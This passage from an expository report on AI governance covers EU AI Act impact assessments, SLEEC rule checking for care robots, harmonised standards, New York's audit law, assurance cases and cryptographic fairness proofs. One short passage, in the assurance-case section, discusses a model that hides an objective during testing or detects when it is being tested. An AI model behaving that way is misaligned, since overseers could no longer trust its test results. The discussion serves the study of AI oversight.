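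Under Article 27, a deployer may, in similar cases, rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider carried out. That saves work when two offices use the same system in the same way. But a provider's assessment cannot cover how much savings the authority's applicants have or how quickly its complaints desk responds, so the authority would have to add those itself.

The article also sets no level of risk at which the deployer must stop. The deployer has to notify the regulator of the results but does not have to wait for approval. The GDPR is stricter. If a DPIA shows a high risk that the organisation has not reduced, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which can order it to stop. The benefits authority might therefore face a stricter review of its use of bank data than of its effect on the right to social protection.

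Automation could reduce or worsen the problem. The Commission plans to turn the final template into an online tool, which would make it easier to complete an assessment without thinking if it filled in standard answers. In *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Rintamäki and Pandit (2024) translate the article's requirements into a machine-readable form, with separate entries for affected groups, risks, oversight and complaint procedures. If regulators received assessments in this form, they could search for every benefits system whose deployer had listed no way to complain, or for authorities that had submitted identical answers.

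Regulators could also look for signs that an assessment influenced a decision, such as a change the authority made to the system, a data source it dropped or a project it abandoned. A year later, they could compare the harms the authority predicted with the complaints it received. If applicants mostly complained about something missing from the assessment, the authority should revise the assessment, since Article 27 requires deployers to update information that is no longer correct.

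## Turning social and legal norms into rules that can be checked

An impact assessment may conclude that the benefits authority should explain a flag to the applicant promptly, but no program can check for promptness until somebody defines it. Computer scientists working with lawyers, ethicists and philosophers have developed a method for writing such definitions, mainly for robots. It covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, or SLEEC for short. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, divide the method into five stages:

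1. List the agent's capabilities, meaning what it can sense and do.
2. Work with stakeholders to turn principles into rules about those capabilities.
3. Check the rules for flaws, such as contradictions.
4. Build the rules into the agent's training data and into guardrails that limit its actions in use.
5. Verify that the agent's design obeys the rules.

A team that runs into a problem can return to an earlier stage. If it still cannot complete every stage, Calinescu and colleagues think it should cancel the agent, and they consider that a good outcome.

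### From a principle to a rule

Their example is ALMI, a prototype home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps them cook and calls emergency support after a fall or in a fire. The team lists the robot's capabilities first because they determine which norms are relevant. A camera, for instance, raises questions of privacy. Norms can also require new capabilities, since a robot with a duty of care needs a way to contact people who can help.

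The team and the stakeholders then choose principles, such as respect for the user's autonomy. A program cannot detect autonomy, so they pick an observable proxy, in this case the user's assent, which the robot checks through voice recognition. Finally, they write rules, each of which has a trigger and a response and may have a deadline and exceptions.

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Deadline | Exception |
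|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mealtime arrives | Tell the user | 10 minutes | If the user is busy, remind her later |
| R2 | Smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support | 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | User is on the floor | Call emergency support | 4 minutes | If she does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

Triggers and responses are events, which happen at a particular moment. Exceptions depend on measures, which are facts the robot can look up when it needs them, such as whether the user assents. The rule language is close to English. The benefits authority could write "when ApplicationFlagged then SendReasons within 5 days unless addressUnknown then PhoneApplicant within 5 days". Checking files against that rule would test accountability, for which the mapping of AI Act duties has only controls.

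The order of a rule's exceptions can change what a robot does. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) analyse a rule for a nursing-home robot. The robot should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but if she is also highly distressed, it should open them anyway. Swapping the two exceptions would make the robot keep the curtains closed for a user who was both undressed and highly distressed.

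### When the robot cannot obey both rules

R2 and R3 look reasonable separately, but the robot sometimes cannot obey both. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call. Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules bans calls for four minutes, although their text mentions three. With the table's figure, the timeline looks like this:

| Smoke alarm sounds at | R2 requires a call between | R3 bans calls until | Can the robot obey both? |
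|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Minutes 0 and 2 | Minute 4 | No |
| Minute 1 | Minutes 1 and 3 | Minute 4 | No |
| Minute 2 | Minutes 2 and 4 | Minute 4 | No |
| Minute 3 | Minutes 3 and 5 | Minute 4 | Yes, by calling after minute 4 |

More generally, let the ban last *b* minutes, let the deadline for the fire call be *d* minutes, and let the alarm sound *s* minutes after the fall. The robot must call between *s* and *s* + *d*. It cannot do so if the ban covers that whole period:

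*s* + *d* ≤ *b*

The earliest possible alarm in this sequence is at *s* = 0, so a clash is possible only if *d* ≤ *b*. Since *d* is two minutes, any shorter ban prevents the clash. A ban of exactly two minutes would still cause a clash if the fall and the alarm came at the same moment, because the language counts both ends of each period. Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute.

This solution assumes that the fall comes no later than the alarm and that the robot registers it only once. If the alarm sounds first and the robot waits a minute before calling, the user may then fall and refuse help, and the ban will last for the rest of the time allowed for the fire call. The robot can avoid this by calling as soon as the alarm sounds. Repeated detections are harder to deal with, because if the robot registers the same fall again every minute, the one-minute bans join up and the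 conflict returns.

An explicit exception for fires would be safer. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority over the ban when they describe how to implement the rules, but their revised R3 omits that priority.

### What the checkers look for

Nobody could check every combination of dozens of rules by hand, so the method uses two kinds of software. One is a model checker, which systematically explores the sequences of events that a formal model allows. Calinescu and colleagues use one to check pairs of rules for conflicts and redundancies. When it finds a conflict, it returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the conflict.

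A satisfiability checker instead treats the whole set of rules as one logical formula and searches for a timeline of events that makes it true. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to look for four kinds of flaw.

| Flaw | Question for the checker | Answer that reveals the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Can this rule's trigger occur without some rule being broken? | No |
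| Redundancy | Can a timeline break this rule and obey all the others? | No |
| Insufficiency | Can a timeline obey every rule and still contain a known harm? | Yes |
| Over-restriction | Can a timeline obey every rule and contain a behaviour the system needs? | No |

The question about conflict detects only rules that always clash. R2 and R3 clash only in certain situations, so the checker looks for a history after which no possible future obeys all the rules. Feng and colleagues' technique does not cover every conflict of this type, so some may remain even when the checker finds none.

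One of their examples of over-restriction involves two rules that seem harmless. After a user falls, the robot must call for support within 10 minutes, and it must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. Together, the rules require it to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, but the stakeholders want it to stay for at least 30.

R3 is over-restrictive too. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule stops the robot from calling for four minutes and never requires it to call afterwards. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by limiting the ban to responsive users. The team then has to go back to the first stage to add a new capability, because the robot must ask the user if she is all right and recognise whether she responds.

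Before the software can check for insufficiency and over-restriction, someone must specify which harms to rule out and which behaviours to preserve, so it cannot detect a harm that no one has thought of.

### How many flaws the tools found

Feng and colleagues tried their checker on nine systems, including care robots, a hospital triage system and a drone that detects tree diseases. Eight stakeholders, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The checker then took less than a minute per system and found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 cases of insufficiency.

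These add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. According to the results table, the stakeholders rejected six further warnings about insufficiency as spurious. If the 38 actually included those six, the total would be 62.

The most common flaw was a missing rule, and 60% of the stakeholders' fixes added one. Feng and colleagues kept the stakeholders separate from the tool's developers, but the stakeholders also co-wrote the paper, so the study cannot show how well outsiders would do.

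### Language models as assistants

A checker treats the names of events as symbols without meaning. Suppose one rule requires a robot to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person sees at once that the rules conflict, but the checker cannot infer from the names that muting prevents the warning.

In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 suggest such relationships for the same nine systems. Stakeholders judged 53 of its 103 suggestions correct. With the correct ones added, the checker found 13 new flaws: six rules that always conflicted with others and seven redundancies. The earlier study's proofs that no rule always conflicted with the rest had assumed that the events were unrelated. Since about half of the model's suggestions were wrong, people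 had to review them before the checker could use them.

In another experiment, a lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for a robot that supports people with dementia, and checked them by hand. The rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. Teams that used the software resolved every flaw it found, although they took at least twice as long.

More recent work uses language models to explain a checker's findings, because a counterexample can be hard for a lawyer or an ethicist to read. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) gave two small groups of experts 25 minutes to fix four deliberate conflicts in a set of rules. Each group fixed all four when using the tool and two when working without it on a different set of rules.

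The paper reports 63% fewer attempts with the tool. That is roughly right for attempts per conflict fixed, which fell from 3.5 to 1.25, but total attempts fell only from 14 to 10. Participants liked the explanations but had some trouble with incorrect syntax. With two groups and one session each with and without the tool, the study can show that the idea is promising but not how large the benefit is.

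### Verifying and enforcing the rules

Once the rules are free of known flaws, the team can check the agent's design against them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which engineers accidentally let ALMI finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The model checker produced a counterexample in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot abandons the task after three minutes and calls for help two minutes later, which breaks R3's four-minute limit.

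The checker works on a model of the robot written in RoboChart, a diagram language for robotics. Other tools can turn the verified model into code. But the proof assumes that the robot perceives correctly, so the team still has to test whether it recognises a fall and understands a mumbled "no".

Runtime enforcement adds a separate program that checks the rules while the agent is working. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built one for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals. The enforcer reads the current conditions, works out which of nine rules apply and sends the robot tasks that override its existing plans. The team can change the rules without reprogramming the robot.

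In 750 simulated cases, the enforcer always chose the action that the rules prescribed. It took 76 milliseconds on average, which is negligible for this kind of robot. The delay grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but the published rule sets are small enough that this doesn't matter. The prototype on a real humanoid robot does not yet implement time limits, so it could not fully enforce a rule like R2.

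The expected answers in these 750 cases came from the rules, so the perfect score shows that the enforcer follows them but not that they are good. One rule tells the robot to show the next exercise after a minute's rest. It has three exceptions, in this order: if the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages her; if it has already encouraged her, it asks how she wants to go on; if the exercise has caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. In De Sanctis and colleagues' translation, an exception applies only if all the earlier ones do, so a patient who completes every repetition but hurts herself would get the next exercise.

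De Sanctis and colleagues explain that they chose the order to avoid needless interruptions, and that the robot's ordinary programming should handle severe problems. But Calinescu and colleagues describe a version of the language in which the outermost exception that holds takes effect, so the robot would alert the nurse. A care home that moved its rules from one tool to another would need to check which exception takes effect in each.

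### Proxies, vague terms and disagreement

The robot can follow a rule and still fail to respect the principle behind it. ALMI's users have cognitive impairments, so one might say yes to anything the robot asks, while another might refuse help because she does not realise that she has fallen. Their answers establish whether they assent, but are poor evidence of what they would want if they clearly understood the situation.

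Fixing a logical flaw can also change what a rule protects. Shortening the ban from four minutes to one removes the conflict with R2, but lets the robot call for help against the user's wishes after one minute. The checker would not flag this unless somebody had listed such a call as a harm. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient, and cite Alan Turing's view that no rules can cover every conceivable circumstance.

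Some conditions are also matters of degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) replaces yes-or-no conditions such as "dressed" with scores between 0 and 1. In one example, a user scores a top at 0.4, trousers or a skirt at 0.5 and a nightgown at 0.8, and sets the threshold for being dressed at 0.8. A top and trousers together reach the threshold, and so does a nightgown alone. This lets the user decide what counts as dressed, which seems right for her own privacy. Distress is harder to score. The paper uses heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature, adjusted for age, but a frightened person with a steady pulse might get a low score.

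Stakeholders may disagree about the reason for a rule they all accept. De Sanctis and colleagues asked four experts to review their rules, one of which stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One expert saw this as a legal requirement, while two saw it as protecting the patient's autonomy. The researchers chose to treat it as a legal requirement. The robot's behaviour is the same either way, but the choice could matter later if the team has to rank autonomy against another principle.

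Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, try to expose such disagreements earlier. They write human values as goals alongside the system's technical goals, then derive SLEEC rules from them, so that stakeholders can negotiate conflicts during design. They have demonstrated the approach on one system, a network of body-worn medical sensors. Calinescu and colleagues also call for better methods of deliberation, and accept that a team may have to cancel a project if its stakeholders cannot agree. Software can show stakeholders exactly where their demands conflict, but it does not give them a reason to prefer one demand to another.

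### Equity across a population

SLEEC rules suit duties owed to an individual at a particular time, such as sending a letter or asking for consent. They are much less suited to equity between groups. As Feng and colleagues define them, the rules allow or forbid each timeline separately. If the rules allow the benefits system to flag one honest applicant in group B, they allow it to flag all of them. A rule about a single application cannot require the false positive rates of 7.4% and 15.6% to move closer together, because each rate is calculated over many applications. Individual fairness poses a similar problem because it requires comparing two people's timelines.

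The authority could get around this by calculating the rates elsewhere and supplying the gap to the rules as a measure. It might write "when MonthlyReview and gapInPoints > 2 then SuspendFlagging within 1 day". The checker could then test whether this rule conflicts with another, such as a duty to screen every application within a week. But the authority would still have to make the disputed choices, including the limit of two percentage points.

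*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) raises the possibility that existing specification languages cannot express certain requirements. Some requirements may also be undecidable, meaning no general procedure could always determine whether a system meets them.

### Agents built on language models

The rule language starts from a fixed list of events, which is available for a robot with known sensors and movements but not for a language model that writes letters. For instance, the authority's AI agent could reveal an applicant's disability to a landlord without naming it, by asking whether the bathroom has grab rails.

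To apply a rule against such disclosures, the authority would need a second program to read each draft and report an event such as DisabilityDisclosed. If that program missed 5% of disclosures, the guardrail would miss them too, even if the rules were flawless. Verifying the design would not help much either, because it requires a model of how the agent behaves, and a large language model does not come with one.

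Calinescu and colleagues intend their method for chatbots as well as robots. They list how to link abstract norms to an agent's low-level actions as an open problem, and suggest that detailed simulations of the agent and its surroundings could help. They also want agents to adapt to the norms of new users, which would make it harder to preserve guarantees established during development.

The rules fit better when an agent acts through software tools, because its developer decides which tools exist. Opening a record, sending a message and changing a payment are distinct events that a program can log or block. The authority could forbid the agent from opening an applicant's medical file while it is writing to a landlord, and enforce that rule without interpreting the letter. The authority would still need to test the letters, because the agent might have learned about the disability from another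 part of the application.

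## Standards, audits and assurance cases

The benefits authority could now have robustness scores for its system, false positive rates for groups A and B, leakage test results, an impact assessment and a log of broken rules. These records don't establish whether the authority may use the system, or who is responsible if that decision proves wrong. The EU's AI Act addresses this with a procedure borrowed from product-safety law.

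### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The EU AI Act follows the approach the EU already uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. The law states in general terms what a product must achieve, technical standards explain how to achieve it, and the manufacturer shows that its product conforms before selling it. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) points out that the Act is new in extending this procedure from health and safety to fundamental rights, and in applying it to a technology used in every sector instead of to one class of products.

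The Act calls the final check a conformity assessment. Who carries it out depends on the system, as Berendt, Danos and colleagues explain in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (2025). An independent assessor normally checks AI inside a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices. Providers of biometric systems may choose between an outside assessor and an internal check if harmonised standards are available. Providers of most other high-risk systems, including the authority's, check their own work. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list welfare and hiring systems among those that outside bodies evaluate, but the Act does not require outside evaluation of these systems.

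After an internal check, the provider still commits itself by signing a declaration of conformity, attaching the CE mark and registering the system in an EU database. If the system does not comply, the national market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and even the code, order changes, take the system off the market and fine the provider. But the authority may not examine the system until somebody complains, and by then honest applicants in group B may have been waiting months for their money.

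Small providers often have no lawyer to help them comply with the EU AI Act, and free online questionnaires are meant to help instead. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools and ran six test scenarios through eight of them. The tools covered the rules on which systems are high-risk fairly consistently. They did worse on data governance, robustness, cybersecurity and the fundamental rights impact assessment, and their advice often restated a legal duty instead of giving a next step. Tao and colleagues warn that the tools can create a false sense of compliance. The tools were weak on robustness as well as rights, so they do not show the bias towards technical requirements that critics see in compliance work.

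For systems like the authority's, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products now has until 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The dates were delayed partly because the standards were not ready. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only bought itself time.

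### Where the European standards stand

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider may use another method but must justify it, and Berendt and colleagues report that the extra cost and uncertainty usually lead companies to follow the standard. The presumption applies only to the AI Act, so an applicant could still sue under discrimination law.

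The Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) and *AI Risk Management* (DIN, 2026), a notice from the German standards body, give the most recent dates for the three standards that matter most here.

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
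|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; public enquiry in Germany ended on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft; public comment opened in October 2026 |

The only standard that already gives a presumption of conformity covers quality management, or how a provider runs its organisation. Quality management consists largely of controls, such as procedures and assigned responsibilities, which are weak evidence of how an AI system treats people.

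The draft on risk management addresses the problem more directly, because it covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Under CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the provider identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider has to set objective criteria for that judgement, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The supplier of the fraud system would therefore have to choose for itself how many wrongful delays are acceptable and write that number down.

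An annex to the draft covers how to set such criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but it is "informative", meaning that providers can ignore it and still comply with the standard. The draft also counts reviewing documents as verification, so a provider could verify some of its safeguards without testing them.

The draft on bias will help determine how providers test for bias and what counts as fair. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the draft's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The scope also refers to the AI Act, whose Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The final text needs to make clear that the specification cannot override that duty, because the quoted phrase, read alone,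 would let a provider avoid testing for a bias by leaving it out of the specification.

### Whether standards bodies should decide questions of rights

Berendt and colleagues object that the EU has handed choices about rights to unelected private organisations. The European Parliament and the member states can formally object to a harmonised standard but cannot veto it, and the Commission decides what happens next.

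The people who write the standards are also a narrow group. For *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed experts from JTC 21, the CEN-CENELEC committee on AI. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, while those from universities and civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part. The EU AI Act's emphasis on fundamental rights confused the technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver on time.

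A group representing benefit claimants would have trouble even following the committee's work. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC publish the committee's membership, that the minutes were not public and that big technology companies prevailed. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she still wanted more openness from the standards organisations.

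Because of the delays, CEN and CENELEC also decided in October 2025 that some late drafts could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that the fast track includes work on bias. The committee could therefore agree with a criticism of the bias draft but not address it in the first version that providers follow.

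Standards can nevertheless draw on practitioners' expertise more easily than a statute can. Practitioners know how large a sample has to be and which results mislead, and Lewis and colleagues argue that involving them makes specifications technically correct, up to date and easier to apply. A common method also makes results comparable. If every supplier had to report all four of the fairness measures discussed earlier, the authority could compare rival bids.

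The draft on risk management complicates the critics' objection, because CEN and CENELEC let the provider decide how many honest people an authority may delay instead of imposing their own view. The provider profits from the sale and never meets the applicants. Gornet found that standards bodies tend to avoid hard normative choices like this one by keeping their texts general, so the standards largely repeat the ethics charters they ought to make concrete.

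Gornet proposes standards for particular uses instead. A standard for benefit fraud could prescribe the measures, the sample sizes and a random sample of investigations to check the labels, while a ministry or parliament could set the largest gap allowed between groups. This would divide the work sensibly, but organisations that are already late with the general standards would have to write many more.

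### New York City's audit law

A company that assesses its own product has to find fault with something it wants to sell. An outside auditor has less of a conflict of interest, but some remains because whoever commissions the audit usually pays for it. New York City has enforced a requirement for outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that score or classify candidates and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

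The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 120 of 800 women (15%), the ratio for women is 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. The law's requirement to test combinations of characteristics is a strength, but the law leaves out age and disability, and the ratio doesn't measure whether the rejected candidates could do the job.

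The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.3, and keep using the tool, although a low ratio might help a candidate who sued for discrimination.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from only 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published report uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

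Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors struggled to get data and disagreed widely about what a legitimate audit involved.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. The city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls, but complaints would have been rare even with a working helpline, because rejected candidates seldom know that software scored them or how it scored other candidates.

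New York's experience shows how easily an audit law can fail to reach the employers it targets when they decide whether it applies to them and the regulator waits for complaints. It does not show that outside audits fail to find bias, because so few employers can be shown to have had an audit. The EU's database of high-risk systems should make it harder for companies to avoid the rules by deciding they are exempt, because outsiders will at least be able to see that many of these systems exist.

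### Outside investigations and third-party assurance

An outsider can sometimes hold a company to account without any audit law. The campaign group Global Witness found a striking gender gap in who saw job advertisements on Facebook. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's method of delivering the advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October, as Napolitano reports. Global Witness could gather its evidence because anybody can place an advertisement and check the statistics on who saw it. But nobody can lawfully send a public authority thousands of invented benefit claims, so an investigation of the fraud system would need the authority's cooperation.

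*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for outsiders who have that cooperation. It distinguishes an audit, which mostly examines a finished system's results and looks for violations, from assurance, which also examines how people built and used the system and helps them improve it along the way. The prototype consists of a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for everyone involved (including managers, engineers and the communities the system affects), a rubric for scoring the system against good practice, and a template for the final report.

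The rubric would help the benefits authority because it covers stages testers usually skip, starting with whether the organisation needs the system. Amsterdam's fraud model went through extensive bias testing before a pilot showed that it barely improved on the old process.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two working systems, a tool that tags business documents for a large private firm and one that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and reveals problems specific to each system.

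That evidence shows little yet about how well the method would work if other people used it. The researchers applied their own prototype and did not compare it with an ordinary audit of the same systems. They define an effective method as one that causes the desired result, which two trials cannot establish. They accept that the method needs larger and longer studies.

An authority may speak more openly to an assessor who has come to help, particularly if the assessment is voluntary. But a voluntary assessment also leaves the authority free to ignore the report or keep it secret. Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, and a confidential third-party report would have the same limitation.

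### An assurance case for the benefits system

An assurance case sets out each claim about a system next to the evidence for it, so missing evidence is hard to overlook. Safety engineers write such cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

Suppose the authority adopts the more precise of the two fraud systems compared earlier. It flags 660 of 10,000 applicants, 330 of them wrongly, with false positive rates of 2.9% in group A and 6.1% in group B. The authority claims that it is acceptable to use this system to choose which applications to investigate in 2028, provided no investigation delays a payment by more than ten days. The other results in the table are hypothetical.

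| Sub-claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equity: the false positive rates differ by at most 4 percentage points | A difference of 3.2 points on last year's applications | The labels come from past investigations, and nobody has checked a random sample |
| Equity: no smaller subgroup fares much worse | Results by sex and disability within each group | Only 90 honest disabled women in group B |
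| Privacy: outsiders cannot tell whose records are in the training data | The best attack finds 1.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1% | A better attack may exist |
| Privacy: the authority may lawfully use every data source | An inventory and the legal basis for each source | No record of what the authority told housing tenants about reuse |
| Rights: no less intrusive system works nearly as well | Without bank data, the system finds 320 fraud cases instead of 330 | The evidence contradicts the sub-claim |
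| Rights: flagged applicants can contest the decision | All 660 files contain a letter giving reasons | Nobody has asked applicants whether they understand it |

The authority cannot sign this case until it removes the bank data or justifies keeping them. Removing the data would change the system, so the authority would have to repeat the equity and leakage tests before relying on their results.

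The assurance case should also justify the limit of 4 percentage points, because the test shows only that the gap is smaller than the limit. The case should state who chose the limit and why. For example, a ministry might have chosen it after consulting applicants from both groups.

Six reasonable sub-claims can make a weak case even if none fails outright, because the main claim depends on all of them. If a reviewer is 90% confident of each one and they are independent, her confidence that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Real sub-claims are rarely independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but it is a good reason to distrust a list of sub-claims that each look nearly fine.

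*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the step from the measurement to the claim. The equity result is fragile in the second sense until the authority has checked its labels. The claim about lawful data sources is fragile in the first sense if no outsider can see the records behind the inventory.

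A fragile claim may still be true. Seth and Sankarapu also consider behavioural tests sufficient for many claims about bias and robustness that state a definite bound. They are more pessimistic about claims that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. This matters little for a simple scoring system, but would matter a great deal if the authority gave its casework to an AI agent that could detect when it was being tested.

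Finally, a named official takes responsibility by deciding whether the authority can accept the remaining gaps, setting a date for closing each one and signing the assurance case. If a court later finds that the letters were incomprehensible, the assurance case will show that the official knew nobody had asked applicants about them.

### Ethics-assurance patterns and their critics

Writing each case from scratch would be slow, so researchers have published reusable patterns. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) starts from the claim that using a given system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. It divides this into claims about the benefits people receive, the risks they bear and the constraints on their autonomy. A further claim, about justice, is that all three are distributed fairly across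 everyone affected. The paper illustrates the pattern with a hypothetical robot taxi service in a city centre.

The pattern would show that the authority's table is weak because it omits who benefits. The public gains when the authority recovers money from fraud, while honest applicants in group B bear more than their share of the burden. A system might pass separate tests of equity, privacy and rights and still look unfair once someone compares who benefits with who bears the burden.

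Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, raised the most familiar objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not, so analysts should try to show that it is unsafe.

A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had failed to identify the danger properly. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the case had treated it as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

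An authority that has already bought its fraud system would face the same temptation. It could reduce the risk by paying a separate team, perhaps including a claimants' organisation, to challenge the argument before anyone signs it. The team would need access to the evidence as well as the table. It could ask, for instance, which subgroups the authority left out of the equity rows.

An ethics case also has to deal with disagreement about what is acceptable, which a safety case mostly avoids. Engineers and passengers agree that an aircraft should not catch fire, but taxpayers and applicants may disagree about how many wrongful flags are worth the money saved. A pattern can require the authority to state its position on this, but it cannot ensure that the position is correct. A neat diagram may also make a disputed judgement look like an engineering result.

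### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

Suppliers often refuse to show outsiders their models, citing trade secrets or security. Cryptographers have proposed zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a supplier prove that a statement about a model is true without revealing anything else.

A proof about the fraud system might work as follows:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model. The code does not reveal the model, but the supplier cannot later substitute another model that matches it.
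2. The supplier and the auditor fix a set of test cases, *D*.
3. The supplier runs the model on *D* and expresses the whole calculation as a long series of equations.
4. It generates a proof that every equation holds and that the result is within the limit.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the model.

For a limit of 4 percentage points, the supplier proves that it holds a model *M* matching the commitment, for which

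|FPR_A(*M*, *D*) − FPR_B(*M*, *D*)| ≤ 0.04

where FPR is the false positive rate in each group. Apart from a negligible chance of error, a supplier whose model fails this condition cannot produce a valid proof.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for certifying individual fairness. With each decision, the customer receives a certificate showing how far the model's answer stays the same for similar people, much like a certified radius for robustness. A proof shows that the model the company committed to produced both the decision and the certificate, which prevents the company from proving that one model is fair and then using another. Generating these proofs takes a lot of computation, so the method suits small neural networks much better than large language models.

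Such proofs would have helped the journalists in Amsterdam, who had to trust the city's totals. The proofs might also let an authority prove a bias result to an outside auditor without handing over the sensitive data that Article 4a protects.

In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) doubt that cryptographic and statistical checks on AI systems deserve the trust people may place in them. They accept that developers may be tempted to misrepresent their systems and that outsiders have too little access to catch them. The checks are meant to replace trust in developers by turning a question of governance into a calculation. Paris and colleagues argue that this translation depends on assumptions that researchers share but have not examined, and that existing methods contain systematic fallacies. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, so the checks may lead people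 to trust a company that is misrepresenting its systems.

The benefits case shows how a valid proof could mislead. The less precise fraud system wrongly flags 280 of the 1,800 honest applicants in group B (15.6%) and 7.4% of those in group A. If the supplier picks the test cases and includes only 900 of the honest applicants in group B, 70 of whom the system flags, the group B rate in the test file is 7.8% and the gap with group A is 0.4 percentage points. The supplier can then prove rigorously that its system is within the limit on that file.

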